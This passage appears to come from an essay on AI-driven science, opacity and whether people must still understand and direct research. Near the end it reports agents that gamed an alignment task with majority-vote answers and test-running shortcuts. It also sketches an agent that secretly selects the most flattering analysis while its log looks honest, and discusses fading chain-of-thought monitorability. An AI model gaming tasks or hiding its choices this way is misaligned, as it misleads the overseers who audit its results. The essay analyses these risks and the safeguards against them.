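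Human review isn't always a reliable check either. Zenil and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which the accuracy of experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45.5% when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The radiologists were looking at familiar images. A scientist judging a hypothesis that nobody understands would have less knowledge to use in questioning an AI system's output.

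### Processes with no shortcut

Some results may have no explanation for people to find. Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the only way to find out what some processes do is to go through every step, which he calls computational irreducibility.

Compound interest is reducible. Anyone can calculate what a deposit will be worth in 1,000 years from one formula, without working out the 999 years in between. Wolfram's best-known contrasting example is a pattern called rule 30. It starts with a row of white squares that has one black square in the middle, and each new row depends on the one above. A new square is black if exactly one of these statements is true:

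- The square above and to the left is black.
- At least one of the other two squares above it (directly above, and above to the right) is black.

The middle squares of the first four rows are black, black, white and black, and the sequence soon looks random. According to Wolfram, anyone who wants to know the colour of the middle square in the millionth row has to work out the rows before it.

Wolfram argues that this limits AI as much as people. In his view, brains, computers and complex natural processes all perform equally sophisticated computations, so none of them can systematically jump ahead of the others. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar pattern. It continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. Another network had the same trouble with three objects moving under one another's gravity. Both networks were small,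 so their failure is weak evidence about AI in general, and Wolfram's claim that these computations are equally sophisticated is a hypothesis.

Science is still possible because irreducible processes have what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with little effort. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, for example, but the gas's pressure follows a simple law. Wolfram thinks there are infinitely many of these pockets, and that a neural network trained on molecules instead of everyday sights and sounds might find some that people have missed.

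If Wolfram is right, people lose nothing by using a result that has no short explanation, because the AI doesn't have one either. But this doesn't apply to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold doesn't simulate the folding step by step, so it has presumably found a shortcut, and nobody has managed to put it into words. It is also hard to tell whether a short explanation doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. When physicists spend half a year on a detector design and find no general principle, there may be none, or they may need more time.

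### What people lose with an opaque theory

In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot argues that a theory people understand has uses beyond prediction. Scientists can find errors in it, form new hypotheses by analogy with it, explain it to people outside their field and connect it with other disciplines. If AI systems produce theories that nobody understands, people may need AI to explain the theories as well.

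The history of astronomy illustrates the loss. For nearly 1,500 years, most astronomers used Ptolemy's model, in which each planet moves in a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one. Extra circles made the predictions more accurate. Walker argues that scientists switched to Newton's theory because it explained more, since it gave the same cause for the motion of planets and of falling objects on Earth. A program that only predicted the planets' motion, even perfectly, would have given its users no reason to apply it to falling objects.

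It is also harder to know when an opaque theory will fail. Walker notes that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids in living things on Earth. Meteorites contain hundreds of other amino acids, and AlphaFold would need more data to handle proteins made from them. A theory of why proteins fold might show in advance which of its predictions still hold for those proteins.

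Jeannot considers the objection that advanced theories have always been too technical for most people. He replies that specialists could at least argue about those theories, extend them and recognise where they fail. This reply is less effective against someone who expects AI systems to do all this themselves. Language models already find most of the errors in some kinds of published research, and future systems might also be better than people at drawing analogies. Science as a whole might then lose very little if people stopped understanding it, but their loss of understanding would still matter if one purpose of science is to help people understand the world.

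### The case for human understanding and direction

Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, argued in October 2026 that people should continue to lead research even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient at it. They assume AI has these advantages so that better models cannot make their argument out of date. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but nobody could then explain why a vaccine worked, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

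Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is an understanding of the world that people share, pass on to new researchers and use for human ends. They think this understanding is valuable in itself and also lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of its AI systems. They also think a society can't really govern itself unless it can question what it relies on.

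From this they derive a two-part test. Researchers should delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and challenge the results, and keeps the skills to do so. And accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The most obvious objection is that people could die waiting for a cure that AI working alone would have found years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use a treatment as soon as it had passed clinical trials, while researchers worked on why it works. In an extreme emergency, they would even let AI do the research without human understanding, provided that a democratic process approved the exception and the researchers disclosed it and gave the results priority for later explanation. Democratic approval may be too slow for such an emergency. Their position is still close to that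 of people who favour reliance, since both would use the treatment. The two sides disagree about whether to spend money on explaining it that could have gone to finding the next one, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that this cost is real.

Another objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so that their understanding would count as part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves human ends only if people have it. That will not persuade anyone who thinks science aims at understanding regardless of who has it. Their practical reason is stronger. A system that is accurate today may fail in a new field or pursue aims of its own, so people outside the system need to be able to check it until someone can independently confirm its reliability. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would weaken if researchers solved the alignment problem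 and could prove they had.

Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that knows human values perfectly and could therefore choose the research questions. They compare it to a program that predicts an election with certainty. Announcing the prediction would not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from the vote. The comparison works well for major priorities, but few people would want to vote on which of two solvents to try first, and they allow researchers to delegate such routine choices.

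The next objection is that researchers lose understanding of their methods all the time. Few could do by hand what their statistical software does, for example. But someone else, such as the people who wrote the software, usually still understood it and could answer questions about it. AI can take over a task without anyone still understanding how it is done, and can also take over the checking that would have revealed its mistakes.

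Their practical proposals are modest. A paper with a result found by AI would state whether any person can explain why it holds, and later papers would state when they depend on such a result. Mathematicians have long done something similar when they publish theorems that explicitly assume the Riemann hypothesis. People would first try to explain results that would do serious harm if they failed and results on which many others depend, so the Riemann proof would be among the first. Reviewers can also catch a false claim of understanding by asking the authors to explain the result.

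They say the wording of the two-part test began as a suggestion from Claude. This is consistent with the test, as long as they can defend it themselves.

### Scientists already depend on one another

The remaining objection goes back to the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that scientists already depend on results they cannot check themselves. A team testing a drug may include a chemist and a statistician who cannot check each other's work. Neither has all the evidence for the team's conclusion, but both can reasonably accept it. If people had to check all the evidence themselves to know a result, few would know the results of a modern study, even among the researchers who conducted it.

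Relying on AI might be similar to the ways scientists already rely on things they don't understand. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as an example of an opaque system that scientists can rely on once they have established that it is reliable. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) goes further and argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, even though it does not reveal the principles behind its predictions.

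Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, distinguishes trust from reliance. On a widely accepted view, scientists who depend on one another's work must trust their colleagues as well as rely on them. A person relies on a thermometer but trusts a colleague, who can answer for a mistake. If nobody knows what a neural network has learned, scientists have nobody to trust in this way.

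Boge and Paul Grünke, building on Humphreys, distinguish between processes that one person cannot know completely and processes that nobody can. This distinction helps to show where Hardwig's comparison stops working. A chemist who doesn't understand the statistics can ask a statistician, but with some AI results there may be no one to ask.

However, people can overrate an expert's answers. As the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out, human minds are often opaque to one another, and sometimes to themselves. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance, then give a reason that had little to do with how they recognised it. Questioning an expert is useful mainly because other people can check the answers and because the expert has a reputation to lose.

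### What could take the expert's place

For AI, a record of past accuracy could partly replace an expert's judgment. If a system answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 1%, since a system with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. But this applies only to similar questions. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on more than 150,000 measured structures, and the program can predict more than 200 million. For most of those proteins, confidence in the prediction depends on their resemblance to proteins whose structures people have measured. Results that nobody understands are likely to have the fewest known answers to compare them with.

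A named person could be accountable for the result. Heidari and Mohseni want someone to answer for each conclusion, and Mo wanted the same for each contribution an AI makes. If nobody knows why the result is true, this person cannot explain that, but can explain why it was reasonable to rely on it, by describing how the system performed on similar cases, which independent tests the result passed and what would happen if it were wrong. A doctor who prescribes lithium is in roughly this position. This works only if the person had the authority and the time to reject the result.

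Even when someone is accountable for an AI's answer, people must still decide how much weight to give it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a superior system's answer should count as one reason among others rather than replace a person's own reasons. One of his arguments is that people who keep judging for themselves keep their skills.

This doesn't waste the AI's advantage, as an example shows. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a human expert does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand.

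| | Share of cases | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 68% | 98% |
| They disagree | 32% | 89% |

The expert should still side with the AI when they disagree. But 70% of the AI's mistakes are among the disagreements, so an extra test in those cases, about a third of the total, could catch most of its errors. The benefit disappears if the expert sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it, as the radiologists tended to do. Heidari and Mohseni therefore advise researchers to form their own interpretation before they ask for the AI's.

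The example also assumes that the expert does better than chance. When a hypothesis uses concepts that no one recognises, a person's opinion may add nothing, and the extra evidence would have to come from experiments or independently built systems.

### Checking a result and checking how it was reached

In its April 2026 account of the automated alignment researchers, Anthropic warns that people may later struggle to verify the models' ideas and may not notice if something has corrupted them. It calls this possible outcome an "alien science". An ordinary record of accuracy could miss this danger. Zenil is mainly concerned that people may be unable to understand a sound result, while Anthropic adds that an unsound result may look sound.

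The agents in the experiment were supposed to find ways for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. When the task was to judge whether computer code was right, an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the result. Both tricks could produce correct answers, but they showed nothing about learning from a weak teacher. Someone who saw only the scores would have counted them as successes.

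People could follow what these agents had done, so the alien science Anthropic describes is still a forecast. But the agents' tricks explain why the company wants people to inspect methods as well as results, and wants evaluations that the agents cannot tamper with.

How much the method matters depends on the claim. People can check a proof without knowing how it was found, and they can test a battery material by measuring the energy it stores. But when a paper claims that one training method is better than another, the work behind it can contain failures that people can find only by reading the code and logs, as the audits of automated papers showed.

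Inspecting the method is becoming harder in one respect. Many language models write out intermediate steps that people or other programs can read before they answer. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this to better basic training and expects written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models improve. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and says this was unintended.

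| Check | What it examines | Effect of less visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, laboratory test or replication | The result | None |
| Code, data and a log of the agent's actions | What the agent did | The check still works, but shows less about why |
| Written reasoning | How the agent made its choices | The check covers less of the work |

The loss is smaller than it may sound, because written reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer. An agent that works for days also leaves code, files and messages, and these exposed the leaked answers in the agents' own journal.

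But some of an agent's choices would not appear in its log. Suppose an agent can analyse a dataset in five ways. If it runs all five and reports the most flattering result, the log shows five runs, and an auditor can object. But the agent could instead predict, without writing anything down, which analysis will look best, and run only that one. The log would then show a single analysis that looks honest. The detailed records that Mo and others propose would include that analysis but not the reason the agent chose it.

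Researchers can guard against this without reading the agent's reasoning. They can require the agent to choose its analysis before it sees the data, as the Tokyo agents set their criteria before the experiment. They can also repeat the chosen analysis on new data, where an advantage that came from selection should shrink or disappear. Both take time, and the second needs measurements that may be expensive or impossible to repeat.

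Written steps have also helped people learn how a model solved a problem. When the steps are missing, people can ask the model for an explanation afterwards, perhaps through an AI teacher like the one Krenn and Champion propose. That explanation could be clear and useful without describing how the model reached its answer. A chemist who wants to know why a material works can accept this as long as the explanation correctly predicts how the next material behaves, but an auditor checking whether the model cheated needs to know what it actually did.
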